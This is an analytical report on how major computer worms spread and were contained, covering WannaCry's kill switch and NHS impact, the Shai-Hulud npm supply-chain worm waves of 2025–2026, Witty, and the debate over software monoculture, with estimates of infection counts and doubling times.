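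A search for sinkhole counts from 2025 or 2026 found none, though some may exist. If the number of addresses had kept falling from 700,000 in 2015 at the median rate that Asghari and colleagues measured, about 4,000 would be left in 2026, or about 40,000 at the rate of the slowest countries. Both figures could be too low, because the machines that stay infected longest are probably the ones nobody maintains.

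## WannaCry, 2017

WannaCry combined a worm with ransomware, a program that encrypts the files on a machine and demands money to unlock them. It got in through a flaw in the Windows service that shares files over a network, the same service Conficker A had attacked through a different flaw. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017. In April a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked attack tools linked to the US National Security Agency (NSA), according to IBTimes UK's *How global WannaCry ransomware attacks were culled by this accidental hero*. One of these tools, EternalBlue, exploited the flaw. The outbreak began on 12 May, 59 days after the patch. In December the US government blamed it on North Korea.

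### Spread without a click

Windows computers use a protocol called SMB to read and write files on one another. The EternalBlue exploit let a sender run code on an unpatched machine that accepted SMB requests. The worm used it to copy itself to the machine and run, so nobody had to open an attachment or click a link. Each copy attacked machines on its own network and at random internet addresses. The attack often failed at first, and a copy tried each address up to five times. The worm also used a backdoor called DoublePulsar, which let it enter a machine without using EternalBlue again. The ransomware part then encrypted the machine's files and displayed a demand for $300 in Bitcoin.

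The usual estimate is that WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), a report by the UK's public spending watchdog, puts them in at least 100 countries. Mackenzie, in *WannaCry Aftershock*, a 2019 study for the security company Sophos, says 150. The 200,000 figure probably came from Kryptos Logic, the security company whose server recorded the worm's calls to its kill-switch domain. The company thought the figure too low, but its own estimates differ. Its report *WannaCry* (2017), published two weeks after the outbreak, estimates that the ransomware ran on a few hundred thousand machines before the kill switch took effect. *Prepared Testimony of Salim Neino, Chief Executive Officer, Kryptos Logic* (2017), given to Congress in June, suggests that one to two million systems were affected in the same period.

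| Count | What it measures |
|---|---|
| About 100,000 | Addresses that called the domain in the first two days (Kryptos Logic) |
| About 727,000 | Addresses that called it in roughly two weeks (Kryptos Logic) |
| A few hundred thousand | Machines hit by the ransomware before the kill switch (Kryptos Logic) |
| 1 to 2 million | Machines affected before the kill switch (Neino) |
| 2 to 3 million | Machines the worm broke into afterwards, without encrypting them (Kryptos Logic) |

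Only the first two rows are counts, and both began hours after the worm started spreading. They include machines infected before then only if those machines restarted and contacted the domain. The estimates for those early hours are therefore extrapolations, and neither is reliable enough to replace the usual figure.

Wikipedia's *WannaCry ransomware attack* cites a Kaspersky count in which 98 percent of affected computers ran Windows 7 and less than 0.1 percent ran Windows XP, the older system that news reports first blamed and that Microsoft had stopped supporting in 2014. Mackenzie gives over 97 percent for Windows 7. Both figures come from antivirus companies, whose customers may run XP less often than other people do. But a small test by Kryptos Logic supports them. Its researchers exposed two versions of XP to an infected machine, and neither was infected over the network, though one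 crashed at random. A Windows 7 machine was infected after several attempts.

Microsoft released an emergency patch for XP and Server 2003 on the day of the outbreak. Because XP machines rarely spread the worm, this patch probably did little to slow it, though it closed the flaw to later attacks. A patch had been available since March for most of the machines that spread WannaCry.

### The health service

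In England the worm disrupted at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service (NHS) trusts, which run hospitals and other services. It infected 34 of them and locked staff out of their machines. The other 46 reported no infection, but some had shut down their own systems as a precaution and others relied on an infected trust for records or test results. The worm also infected 595 GP practices.

The National Audit Office reports 6,912 cancelled appointments, including operations. NHS England estimated the total at 19,494 by adding the usual number of follow-up appointments, but it never counted the actual number. At least 139 patients with an urgent referral for suspected cancer lost their appointments. Five hospitals had to send some emergency patients elsewhere. The worm infected 1,220 pieces of diagnostic equipment, about 1 percent of the total, and trusts disconnected other equipment to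 protect it. No trust reported harm to a patient, and no NHS organisation is known to have paid the ransom.

As in 1988, turning off email left sites without advice. Many trusts could not receive messages from the national bodies, so staff shared information by telephone and WhatsApp. The NHS had a plan for such an attack but had never rehearsed it locally, and at first it was unclear who was in charge.

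All the infected organisations had unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows. Most infected devices ran Windows 7. NHS Digital, the service's technology body, had sent alerts to patch it on 17 March and 28 April, but no national body checked whether trusts had acted on them. About 5 percent of NHS equipment still ran Windows XP, including some MRI scanners that only the supplier could update. According to NHS Digital, better-managed firewalls would have protected even unpatched organisations from the worm. Large trusts were overrepresented among those infected, and some told the auditors that mergers had left them with many versions of Windows to maintain.

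### The check that stopped it

On a new machine, WannaCry first tried to connect to a web address with a long, random-looking name. If the connection succeeded, the program exited. Nobody had registered the name, so the connection failed and the program installed itself, attacked other machines and encrypted files.

Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher at Kryptos Logic who wrote as MalwareTech, registered the domain on the afternoon of 12 May. According to the account he published the next day, *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (MalwareTech, 2017), he came home from lunch at about 14:30 British time to find reports of attacks all over the NHS. A fellow researcher gave him a copy of the program. He ran it on a test machine, saw it call an unregistered domain, and registered the name at once. Neino puts the discovery at about 15:00 British time, an hour before NHS England declared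 a major incident.

Hutchins did not know at first that he had stopped the worm. His job included looking for unregistered domain names that malware used, and he had registered several thousand in the past year. He pointed them at sinkholes to count infected machines, and sometimes this also let him take control of the malware. This time he expected to track infections. An analyst at another company soon found that the same program would no longer run, but neither of them understood why.

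At 18:23 Hutchins asked a colleague to check whether the worm would switch to other domains. The colleague reported, wrongly, that registering the name had set off the encryption. A researcher at the security company Proofpoint had just posted the opposite. Hutchins settled it by running the worm twice, first with the domain reachable and then with it blocked. It encrypted the test machine only the second time. The kill switch had been working for more than three hours by the time people learned of it that evening, which is when the National Audit Office dates it.

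Mackenzie calls the registration a lucky break. Virus Bulletin's *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* (2017) argues that researchers register such names so routinely that somebody was bound to do it. That seems right, but the timing still mattered. Records of attempts to look up the domain show that the campaign began at about 08:00 UTC, six hours before the registration. If the worm grew from one machine to 200,000 in that time, it doubled about every 20 minutes, slightly faster than Code Red. This estimate depends more on the number of machines infected at the start than on the number at the end. Assuming two million at the end shortens the doubling time only to 17 minutes, while assuming 100 at the start lengthens it to 33.

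The two main theories about the check are that it was a deliberate off switch and that it was a clumsy attempt to avoid analysis. Researchers often run malware in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and some sandboxes answer every web request so that the program behaves as if it were online. An answer from an unregistered name is therefore a sign that the program is in a sandbox. Hutchins and Mackenzie both favour the second theory. Hutchins points to Necurs, another piece of malware, which tries five random names and stops if they all lead to the same address. WannaCry always tried the same name, so one registration made every copy behave as if it were in a sandbox. Anyone could have operated a deliberate off switch, which counts against the first theory, but the worm's author has never explained the check.

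### Where the domain did not answer

The kill switch worked only on machines that could reach the domain directly. Many organisations send all web traffic through a proxy, an intermediate server that can inspect or block it. WannaCry ignored proxy settings, so on these networks its request to the domain failed and the attack went ahead. The SANS Internet Storm Center warned administrators not to block the domain, and advised them to make sure their machines could reach it without a proxy or else to redirect the name to their own web server. According to Kryptos Logic, some firewall operators and internet providers may have blocked the domain for a time, which would have put their users' machines at greater risk.

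The kill switch left newly infected machines almost no time to infect others, provided the domain answered, but it did not reduce the number of vulnerable machines. If the call to the domain failed on a fraction f of newly infected machines, the reproduction number R fell to f times its earlier value. With an R of 20, as in the invented worm described earlier, the call would have to succeed on more than 95 percent of machines for the outbreak to shrink. But failures were concentrated in particular networks, so R stayed as high as before in an office where every call failed, while it was close to zero across most of the internet.

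### What the sinkhole did for infected machines

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in eWeek's *WannaCry Ransomware Kill Switch Triggered as Exploit Risk Remains*, stressed that the sinkhole would not repair machines already infected. Their files stayed encrypted. A copy already running could go on attacking other machines for up to 24 hours, then stopped until its machine restarted. At each restart it contacted the domain again, and it closed if it got an answer or attacked for another day if it didn't. Patching an infected machine did not stop it from attacking others either, because the patch only blocked incoming attacks.

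After the domain was registered, the worm closed without installing itself whenever it broke into a machine and reached the domain. The owner saw nothing wrong and had no reason to patch the machine, so the worm could break in again minutes later. Each break-in produced another call to the sinkhole. Kryptos Logic describes an organisation where the calls began with a single infection on 18 May and reached almost 150,000 by 25 May. The company suggests that between 15,000 and 150,000 machines were involved, but far fewer could have produced the same total if the worm entered each of them many times.

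The calls are also weak evidence about the attacking machines. Any copy of the worm that reached the domain would have shut down, so the attacks presumably came from machines whose calls had failed. A few such machines on a large, unpatched network would have been enough to cause many calls. Neino reported about 275,000 blocked attempts over two days in June at a hospital on the US east coast, and thought the hospital probably still did not know about them.

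The number of calls grew for months. Kryptos Logic counted 14 to 16 million prevented infections in the first two weeks and over 60 million after a month. Its year-end post, *WannaCry* (2017), gives a running total of about 900 million. The number grew partly because people kept setting up new machines from copies of Windows made before the patch, and an infected neighbour could reach these machines before they had updated. Firewall changes also exposed machines that had been out of reach. In July, one US cloud provider accounted for 6 million calls in two days. WannaCry thus had a steady inflow of susceptible machines, which can make an infection endemic.

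All this depended on one domain staying online, and attackers tried to take it offline. Kryptos Logic says a botnet called Mirai flooded its servers with traffic in the first days, and several other floods followed. The servers stayed up, with Amazon and Cloudflare offering backup. If the servers had failed in the first 48 hours, new infections would again have encrypted files and spread.

### Variants without the check

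Hutchins had warned on 13 May that somebody could remove the check. Altered versions appeared the next day. In *WannaCry new variants detected* (2017), the researcher Matt Suiche (msuiche) reports finding one that called a different domain. He registered the domain, which soon stopped about 10,000 machines in 76 countries from spreading that version. Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) reports another domain, registered on 15 May, that received about one call a second. Kryptos Logic wondered why anyone would change the kill switch instead of removing it, and suspected that somebody with basic skills had edited the original file.

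Someone also uploaded a version with no working check on 14 May to VirusTotal, a site that scans suspicious files. Its ransomware did not work because the archive holding the encryption program was damaged. Nobody had yet seen this version on a victim's machine.

A variant of WannaCry halted production at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for Apple and others, in an outbreak that began on the evening of 3 August 2018. Two days later, TSMC (2018) said it had recovered about 80 percent of the affected factory tools and expected to lose about 3 percent of its third-quarter revenue. SecurityWeek's *Chip Giant TSMC Says WannaCry Behind Production Halt* reports that the stoppage lasted two days. According to TSMC's annual report for that year, a new piece of equipment arrived with the malware already on it, staff made a mistake when they installed it, and the company's firewalls failed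 to stop the spread. If the factory network had no route to the internet, even the original version of WannaCry would have spread, because it could not have reached the kill-switch domain.

### The harmless copies that survived

Mackenzie set out to explain why Sophos was still blocking so many attacks when hardly anyone was reporting encrypted files. Between October and December 2018, the company's software found and removed WannaCry 5.1 million times on customers' unpatched machines. It detected 12,481 different files. The three most common made up half of the detections, and the original file accounted for only 40.

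Mackenzie was able to obtain 2,725 of the files, which accounted for 97.8 percent of detections. All of them bypassed the kill switch and contained a corrupt ransomware archive. He ran a selection, including the ten most common, and none encrypted anything. The most common file, with 29 percent of all detections, was the one that somebody had uploaded to VirusTotal on 14 May 2017. The next two were variants of it with the same damaged archive.

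Hutchins, quoted in SearchSecurity, explained that amateurs had edited out the kill switch so crudely that they broke the ransomware. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont pointed out that somebody could repair it.

According to Mackenzie, the broken copies lasted because owners had so little reason to look for them. This is plausible, since a ransom note immediately alerts owners, who then clean or replace the machine. But the Sophos data cannot show how much the lack of a ransom note helped, because the broken copies also ignored the kill switch, and that alone would have let them outspread the original. Separating the two effects would require a version that ignored the kill switch but still encrypted files, and Mackenzie found none.

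Mackenzie also claims that the broken copies acted as a kind of vaccine. He says WannaCry checks whether a machine already has the worm and skips it if so, which would protect machines with a broken copy from a working one. But Kryptos Logic, which reprinted part of the worm's code in its year-end post, wrote that the worm attacks vulnerable machines whether or not they are already infected. Mackenzie describes no test of his claim and does not estimate how many machines were protected. The broken copies may have kept some working ones out, but the evidence is weak.

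All these figures come from the vendor, Sophos, and count blocked attacks on its customers, so they don't show how many machines were infected. Sophos recorded 4.3 million detections in August 2019, up from an average of 1.7 million a month in late 2018, but Mackenzie warns that growth in the number of customers can produce such a rise.

Mackenzie believed that only the sinkhole was preventing a second outbreak. He quotes Jamie Hankins, who had worked on the kill switch with Hutchins, as saying that it prevented about 60 million ransomware attacks in June 2019 alone. That is less than half the monthly average for the second half of 2017, about 140 million, but it is still hard to reconcile with 40 sightings of the original file in three months. The original may have survived mainly on networks without Sophos software, or many of the calls may have come from altered copies. About half of Mackenzie's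 samples had a changed or missing domain name, but the others apparently still called the original domain and kept running when it responded. Those calls would have reached the sinkhole without preventing any attacks.

If the domain went offline, the altered copies would carry on as before. The original would start encrypting files and spreading again wherever it still reached unpatched machines. The size of that outbreak would depend on how many working copies are left, which the number of calls does not measure.

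WannaCry was still attacking machines in 2025. Kaspersky's *IT threat evolution in Q3 2025* reports that it attacked 7.08 percent of the company's users who faced ransomware from July to September. It ranked fourth, behind three generic labels, which made it the most common named family. Kaspersky's *IT threat evolution in Q2 2026. Non-mobile statistics* counts more than 71,000 users who faced ransomware between April and June 2026. If WannaCry's share was still about 7 percent, it attacked around 5,000 of them. Like the later Conficker figures, these count blocked attacks, not infected machines. No sinkhole count for 2025 or 2026 has turned up to show how many infected machines remain.

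## Shai-Hulud, the npm package worm, 2025

In September 2025 a worm began to spread through npm, the registry for shared JavaScript code. It published stolen credentials in online folders called "Shai-Hulud", the name of the giant sandworms in Frank Herbert's *Dune*, and became known by that name. The worm arrived inside software that developers installed on purpose and spread by using their publishing rights, so it did not need an unpatched flaw. GitHub owns npm, so one company could delete the infected packages at their source, which nobody could do with Code Red or Slammer.

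### One account, many packages

GitHub calls npm the largest package repository in the world and says that people publish over 30,000 packages there each day. A package is a piece of code that programmers can build into their own work. Most packages depend on others, so installing one can bring in dozens written by strangers. Many projects also accept any newer version that should be compatible and fetch it automatically at the next installation.

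The people who maintain a package often publish it with a token, a string of characters that lets a program use their account. Anyone who steals the token can release a new version under the maintainer's name. npm also allowed a package to run a script during installation, whether on a developer's laptop or on a build server, which installs packages many times a day with nobody watching.

Unit 42 (2025), the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes how the worm worked. When somebody installed an infected package, its script searched the machine for npm tokens, GitHub tokens and keys to cloud services. It sent these credentials to the attacker and posted them in a public GitHub repository, or project folder, under the victim's account. If it found an npm token, it logged in as the victim, added itself to the victim's other packages and published new versions of them.

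The first version of the worm therefore couldn't spread from a machine without publishing rights, though it still stole any other credentials stored there. The worm didn't search for targets, so the formula for random probing doesn't apply. Its reproduction number R was the number of times people installed one account's infected packages before somebody removed them, multiplied by the share of installations that gave the worm a new publishing account.

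### September 2025

The first known infected package appeared on 14 September at 17:58 UTC, according to the security company ReversingLabs. Socket (2025), another security company, reported more than 40 infected packages on 15 September and nearly 500 on 16 September, but Krebs on Security (2025) counted at least 187 that same day. A week later, *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, put the number at over 500.

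These counts probably differ because some include every infected version of a package. Briefly's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks* gives 195 packages and over 500 malicious versions, which fits both sets of figures.

The worm spread from one package to 187 by the end of 16 September, so the number of infected packages doubled about every seven hours or less on average. But the growth came in bursts. ADGM, the Abu Dhabi financial centre, reports that the largest, at 01:14 UTC on 16 September, infected nearly 100 packages in one push. A few accounts with many packages could produce such a jump, so the number of packages is a poor measure of how many developers the worm had reached.

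According to GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain*, the company learned of the worm on 14 September, the day it appeared. Even if that date is in Pacific time, GitHub knew at least 18 hours before the largest burst. It deleted more than 500 "packages" (probably versions) and blocked uploads that contained known traces of the worm, but it doesn't say when it took these steps. The CERT Coordination Center's *NPM supply chain compromise exposes challenges to securing the ecosystem* (2025) described the count as still growing on 29 September, but gave it as "over 500", the same as CISA's count six days earlier, so most of the spread was probably over by 23 September.

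GitHub claims that the worm could have caused an "endless stream of attacks" without timely action by the company and maintainers. Deletion and blocking seem to have ended the first wave, but the next began about ten weeks later.

### November 2025

Attackers uploaded the first packages of the second wave between 21 and 23 November, according to mnemonic's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 supply chain campaign rapidly spreading through npm packages and GitHub*. Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido noticed them early on 24 November. Aikido first counted 425 packages, according to *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2025). The security company Datadog later counted 796, as cited in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

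Hackread's *Shai Hulud npm Worm Impacts 26,000+ Repos in Supply Chain Attack* (2025) describes a hundredfold increase since September, but that figure compares about 180 packages in the first wave with 19,000 GitHub repositories in the second. Counted in packages, the second wave was about four times as large. The worm created the repositories to hold stolen credentials, and Wiz's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Supply Chain Attack* reports over 25,000 of them across about 350 users, or roughly 70 each.

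The new version ran before installation instead of after, so it could act even if the installation failed. If it could neither find credentials nor send any out, it tried to destroy the user's files. This probably did little to slow the worm's spread, because it could not spread from such a machine anyway.

According to breached.company, a copy of the worm that found no valid credentials on its machine searched GitHub for those that other copies had posted. This made the worm less dependent on what each machine contained. One usable token could serve many copies, and a victim who revoked a token did not necessarily stop the copy on the same machine.

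At the peak, about 1,000 new repositories appeared every half hour. GitHub responded by revoking tokens and making the repositories private. On 26 November, two days after the discovery, Wiz still saw valid credentials from hundreds of organisations. In *Stories from the SOC*, incident responders Judd and Nahorney (2025) describe handling several cases in the following weeks.

### New rules and new waves

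After the first wave, GitHub announced that it would abolish npm's old long-lived tokens and limit the newer kind to a lifetime of seven days. The deadline for the old tokens was 9 December, about two weeks after the second wave. GitHub also promoted trusted publishing, in which a maintainer names the automated process that may release a package. npm gives that process a credential that expires within minutes, so there is no lasting token to steal.

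The waves continued in 2026. The table's figures for April to June come from Unit 42. The August count comes from Aikido, as reported in IT Pro's *‘Shai-Hulud: Here We Go Again’*.

| Start | Infected npm packages | How it began |
|---|---|---|
| 14 September 2025 | 195 | Stolen maintainer accounts |
| 21–23 November 2025 | 796 | Stolen maintainer accounts |
| 22 and 29 April 2026 | 5 | Stolen credentials |
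| 11 May 2026 | 169 by the end of the day | A weakness in the TanStack project's build process |
| 19 May 2026 | 323 in about an hour | One maintainer's account |
| 1 June 2026 | At least 32 | A Red Hat employee's GitHub account |
| 4 August 2026 | 444 | A maintainer's GitHub account |

The wave of 11 May got around the short-lived credentials. Attackers proposed a change to the code of TanStack, which makes widely used web libraries. An automated check ran their program, which left a poisoned file in a cache that the release process also used. Eight hours later, a maintainer's routine update started a release. The planted code took the temporary credential, which was valid for only minutes, from the build server's memory and used it to publish 84 infected versions of 42 packages within six minutes.

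These versions carried genuine signed records of their origin, because TanStack's own release process had built them. In June GitHub stopped less trusted processes from changing the shared cache. That month the company Bloom Security reported another weakness in trusted publishing. npm identified a trusted repository by its name, so anyone who registered a name that a maintainer had given up could publish the package. Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) reports that GitHub announced a fix on 2 October. Nobody knows whether attackers had used the flaw.

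A group called TeamPCP claimed the May attack, and the worm's source code appeared on GitHub the next day. GitHub soon removed it, but Datadog believes people had already made several copies. Others had imitated the worm even before the code was released. In February, The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Packages Harvest Crypto Keys, CI Secrets, and API Tokens* (2026) described a similar worm in at least 19 packages, many with names that resembled those of popular tools.

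GitHub made further changes between May and July. Maintainers can now require a second approval before a new version goes public. Version 12 of the npm program turns off installation scripts by default. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating packages, now waits three days before it proposes a new version, unless the update fixes a security problem.

But the approval step is optional, and the change to installation scripts protects only developers who install version 12. Such rules take effect as slowly as a patch that owners have to install themselves. The August wave, called ChainDrop, still used an installation script. It could also infect a developer's computer when they opened an infected project in certain programming tools, as Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* explains.

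### How quickly a package has to disappear

On 8 October 2026 researchers found the worm in a package from Tensorlake, a company whose platform runs AI agents. Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) reports that they detected it about 11 minutes after publication and that npm then removed it. The package had about 12,000 downloads a week, which averages 13 every 11 minutes. For R to reach 1 in that time, one of those 13 downloads would have had to give the worm a new publishing account.

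One of the TanStack packages infected in May had 12.7 million downloads a week, or about 14,000 in 11 minutes. The worm needed only one new account from those downloads to keep going. The real number of infections would be lower in both cases, because many downloads are of older versions, but removal still has to be far faster for a popular package. Dependabot's three-day wait helps because fewer people install a version before anyone has checked it. The February imitator delayed its spreading stage by two to four days, which could outlast that wait if nobody noticed that it had already stolen credentials.

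GitHub scans every new version for malware, but a person checks each detection before the company acts. GitHub says automatic blocking would disrupt hundreds of legitimate releases a day if the scan wrongly flagged even 1 percent of harmless packages. Woollacott (2026), in *Is Shai-Hulud back?*, reports that four releases containing a version of the worm got past npm's scanning in September 2026, after a gap of 111 days, even though researchers had already documented that version.

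### What deletion left behind

Deleting a package from npm does not delete the copies people have already downloaded. Many companies install packages from a private mirror, which keeps its own copies and can go on supplying an infected version. Unit 42 therefore advises victims to clear local and cloud caches. Nobody seems to have counted the infected copies left in them. The same problem arose with code in another programming language, Go, during a separate attack on GitHub accounts in November 2026. The attackers usually reversed their changes within minutes, but *Атака вышла за пределы GitHub* (2026) reports that the proxy server that supplies Go code still held a malicious change to one module.

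The worm could also remain on a machine after its owner removed the package. The May version added itself to the settings of two programming tools, Claude Code and VS Code, and Akamai's *Mini Shai-Hulud* notes that uninstalling the package did not remove these additions. Infected projects on GitHub could last even longer. In October 2026, researchers at the security company JFrog investigated another npm worm, testmetest, and found 42 infected repositories, with activity dating to July. ilsoftware.it's *GitHub, il malware si nasconde dove la ricerca non guarda* explains that the infected files were too large for GitHub's code search to index.

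Stolen credentials remained useful until somebody revoked them or they expired. In GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025), Madison Ficorilli warned that an attacker could keep some tokens and start a new campaign weeks or months later. *Хакеры захватили 4837 аккаунтов GitHub и внедрили похититель секретов в тысячи репозиториев* (2026) reports that an attack in November 2026 used more than 4,800 stolen GitHub accounts, and that Aikido found accounts hit by an earlier attack in October were about 1,000 times as likely to be among them. The attackers may have reused credentials from October, but the two attacks used different tools, and Aikido has not attributed them to the same people. Some accounts may have been badly protected both times.

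Revoking a stolen token could cause damage. The May version left behind a running program that checked the stolen GitHub token every minute for up to 24 hours and deleted the user's files if the token no longer worked. Victims had to stop the program before they revoked the token. If GitHub had revoked stolen tokens in bulk on the first day, it could have destroyed files on many machines.

### Credentials instead of a flaw

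No patch made a developer immune to Shai-Hulud. A fully updated machine was still susceptible if it held a valid publishing token and installed an infected package. Revoking the token stopped the worm from using it, but the developer became susceptible again after creating a new one, as in the SIS model. Deleting an infected package also gave no lasting protection, because the worm could publish another infected version as long as it had a working token.

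The worm's dependence on npm helped it spread and also made it easier to stop. npm delivered each infected version to everyone who requested the latest one, so the worm did not have to find its victims. But GitHub could delete that version, block similar uploads and cancel tokens without the help of the machines' owners, much as a company that hosts an AI model can cut off the model's users. Conficker's opponents had needed the help of more than 100 country registries to block its domain names, and even then they could not remove the worm from anyone's machine.

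Shai-Hulud also returned differently from Code Red, which came back from copies still running on machines with wrong clocks. In the waves of May to August 2026, attackers started again by breaking into an account or a build process. Tokens from earlier waves may have helped them, but this is unproven. Because the source code was public, even removing every copy and revoking every stolen token would not have prevented another wave.

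## How shared software and late patching set the size of each outbreak

Conficker infected more than a thousand times as many machines as the Morris worm, and Slammer doubled more than a thousand times as quickly as Shai-Hulud. The table compares the size and speed of the six outbreaks with the time owners had to patch. Sizes marked "counted" are direct counts, while all other sizes and all doubling times are estimates.

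| Outbreak | Shared component | Susceptible | Infected | Patch to outbreak | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris, 1988 | BSD Unix on Sun 3 and VAX computers | Unknown | Low thousands, 6,000 at most | No patch beforehand | About 1 hour |
| Code Red, July 2001 | Microsoft's web server, IIS | About 360,000 | 359,104 addresses (counted) | 31 days | About 25 minutes |
| SQL Slammer, 2003 | SQL Server 2000 and MSDE | At least 75,000, perhaps 125,000 | At least 74,856 addresses (counted) | About 180 days | 6 to 10 seconds |
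| Conficker, 2008 | Windows file sharing | Part of the 30% of Windows computers without the patch | 5 to 13 million machines | 28 days | 3 hours or less |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Windows file sharing | 2 million or more | Over 200,000 machines | 59 days | 17 to 33 minutes |
| Shai-Hulud, September 2025 | npm publishing accounts | Unknown | 195 packages (counted) | No patch applies | 7 hours or less |

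Even the three counts are not directly comparable, because two are of internet addresses and one is of packages. Conficker's range is from late 2009, a year into its outbreak, while WannaCry's figure is from its first days. Nobody counted the susceptible machines beforehand. The estimate of how many were susceptible to Code Red comes from the curve that CAIDA fitted to the infected addresses, so it is not independent evidence that the worm reached nearly every vulnerable machine. The drop in new infections while the worm was still probing is better evidence of that.

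### Faster but smaller

Slammer spread far faster than Code Red, but Moore and colleagues think it probably infected fewer machines. They can't be certain because their Slammer count is a lower bound. Knight (2003), in *"Slammer" worm chokes the internet*, quotes a much higher estimate of 250,000 from the antivirus company McAfee, and CAIDA (2004) later put the total at 75,000 to 100,000. All these figures are below Code Red's count, although that count may be inflated because machines' addresses changed.

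Faster probing only makes a worm run out of vulnerable machines sooner. Slammer had about a fifth as many vulnerable machines to find as Code Red, which offset only a small part of the advantage it got from probing roughly 700 times as fast.

Speed affects the size of an outbreak when something cuts the growth short. The kill switch stopped most of WannaCry's spread after six hours, when many vulnerable machines were still uninfected, of which the worm later broke into an estimated two to three million. If infections were still doubling every 20 minutes when the kill switch took effect, another hour would have produced about eight times as many. WannaCry's size therefore depended on how fast it spread and when the kill switch's domain was registered, as well as on the number of unpatched machines.

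### Why the patches came too late

All four Windows worms in the table used a flaw that Microsoft had patched between 28 days and six months earlier. The size of these outbreaks depended more on how many machines had the flawed component than on how long the patch had been available. Owners had the most time to patch against Slammer, which was probably the smallest of the four outbreaks, and the least against Conficker, which was probably the largest. But Slammer needed a database program that few machines ran, while Conficker attacked a service that came with Windows.

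*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) described two groups of users who had effectively given up on patching: the many people who neither understood their computers well nor wanted to, and the operators of critical systems, who could not risk a patch that might break something. Microsoft had issued 39 patches by 16 September that year, more than one a week, and according to the paper, patches regularly created new flaws. Some users therefore delayed patches until somebody had tested them, and the trouble with the first Slammer patch gave them good reason to.

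Many other owners didn't know they had anything to patch. Shannon and Moore (2004), in *The Spread of the Witty Worm*, write that many victims of earlier worms appeared not to know what software their machines were running. That fits both Code Red and Slammer, since IIS and MSDE often came with other products, and owners who saw a warning about either one might not realize it applied to them.

Unsupported systems explain little of WannaCry's spread, since hardly any of the computers it affected ran Windows XP, which Microsoft no longer supported. There is stronger evidence that unlicensed copies of Windows contributed to outbreaks, because Conficker infections peaked higher in countries with more software piracy. However, that comparison can't show whether the infected machines were the ones running unlicensed copies.

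Some owners also lacked the means to patch. Spafford objected to blaming the victims of the Morris worm, because many sites had no source code and nobody who could modify their systems. Others ran specialised software or could not afford new versions. He wrote that by 2003, people with little or no training in system administration were running most of the machines on the internet.

### Witty: few machines and one day to patch

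The Witty worm of 2004 attacked firewalls and other security products from one company, Internet Security Systems (ISS). The code these products used to inspect chat traffic had the same kind of flaw that Code Red and Slammer exploited. The security company eEye found the flaw on 8 March. ISS and eEye announced it on 18 March, and ISS released corrected versions. The worm began to spread at 20:45 Pacific time the next day.

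Shannon and Moore estimate that Witty infected at most 12,000 machines and peaked after about 45 minutes. *Exploiting Underlying Structure for Detailed Reconstruction of an Internet-scale Event* (Kumar, Paxson and Weaver, 2005) reports more than 12,000 machines in 75 minutes, but 75 minutes is the exact length of its traffic recordings, so it does not contradict the earlier peak. In *Witty once more*, Mikko (2004) at F-Secure thought 12,000 was on the low side, because the worm had corrupted many machines before they could send much traffic, and others were behind firewalls that might have blocked their probes.

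CAIDA treated the number of infected machines as the number of vulnerable ones. Kumar and colleagues found that this count was slightly too low, because the worm could never reach some vulnerable machines by random probing. It built each target address from parts of two successive random numbers, and this method never produced about 10 percent of all addresses. If vulnerable machines were as common at those addresses as elsewhere, the total number of vulnerable machines was about 13,300.

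The random-probing formula gives a similar timetable. Infected machines sent an average of 970 packets a second at the peak, according to Shannon and Moore. At that rate, with 12,000 vulnerable machines, the formula gives a doubling time of a little over four minutes. CAIDA saw 160 infected machines within the first 30 seconds. Starting from 160, the worm would have reached 90 percent of the 12,000 in about 40 minutes.

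Researchers disagree about how Witty infected so many machines in its first seconds. Shannon and Moore argue that a single copy could not have found them by chance, so the attacker must have used a list of targets or machines he already controlled. Errata Security's *The (wrong) theory* (2014) rejects this explanation. Most of the early victims were at Fort Huachuca, a US Army base in Arizona, and some had addresses the worm could not generate. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the attacker targeted a military base. But they report that some ISS products could be infected by a packet addressed to another machine if the packet crossed a network they were monitoring. One packet might therefore have infected many machines at the base. The early burst made little difference to the final size of the outbreak. By the same formula, a worm starting from one machine would have taken about 70 minutes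 to reach 90 percent.

Witty's fast probing mattered much more. At Code Red's effective rate of 5.3 new addresses a second, a worm that could infect 12,000 machines would take 13 hours to double. If it stayed in memory and machines rebooted once a day at random times, its reproduction number R would be about 1.3, and patching a quarter of the machines would end the outbreak. Speed can therefore determine whether a worm spreads through a small population, even if it has little effect on how many machines a successful worm infects.

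Witty's victims all ran security software, so they had taken more care than most. Shannon and Moore conclude that relying on users to install patches had "failed spectacularly". One day was too little time for Witty's victims to patch. Owners of machines hit by the Windows worms had weeks or months, so releasing patches faster would not have been enough.

### The argument against monoculture

A monoculture is a population of hosts that run the same software and so share the same flaws. Geer and colleagues argued that Microsoft had created one, since Windows made up 94 percent of the consumer operating systems sold in the United States in 2002. The next machine a Windows worm reached was therefore very likely to run Windows too. Spare machines protect against random failures but not against a worm that can also infect the spares. The remedy was to use different kinds of system.

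They proposed that no operating system run on more than half the computers in a government or a critical industry. They also wanted Microsoft to publish its interfaces and offer Office on other systems, so that people could switch. The trade group that published the report had already warned about software monopolies during the US antitrust case against Microsoft. Geer lost his job at the security company @Stake after the report came out, according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006).

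The growth equation supports part of the argument. If half as many machines had been running IIS in 2001, Code Red would have infected about 180,000 and doubled every 50 minutes, which is a smaller outbreak but still a very large one. Witty also spread through a product with much less than a monopoly, so a 50 percent limit on market share would not have stopped it.

### Replies to the argument

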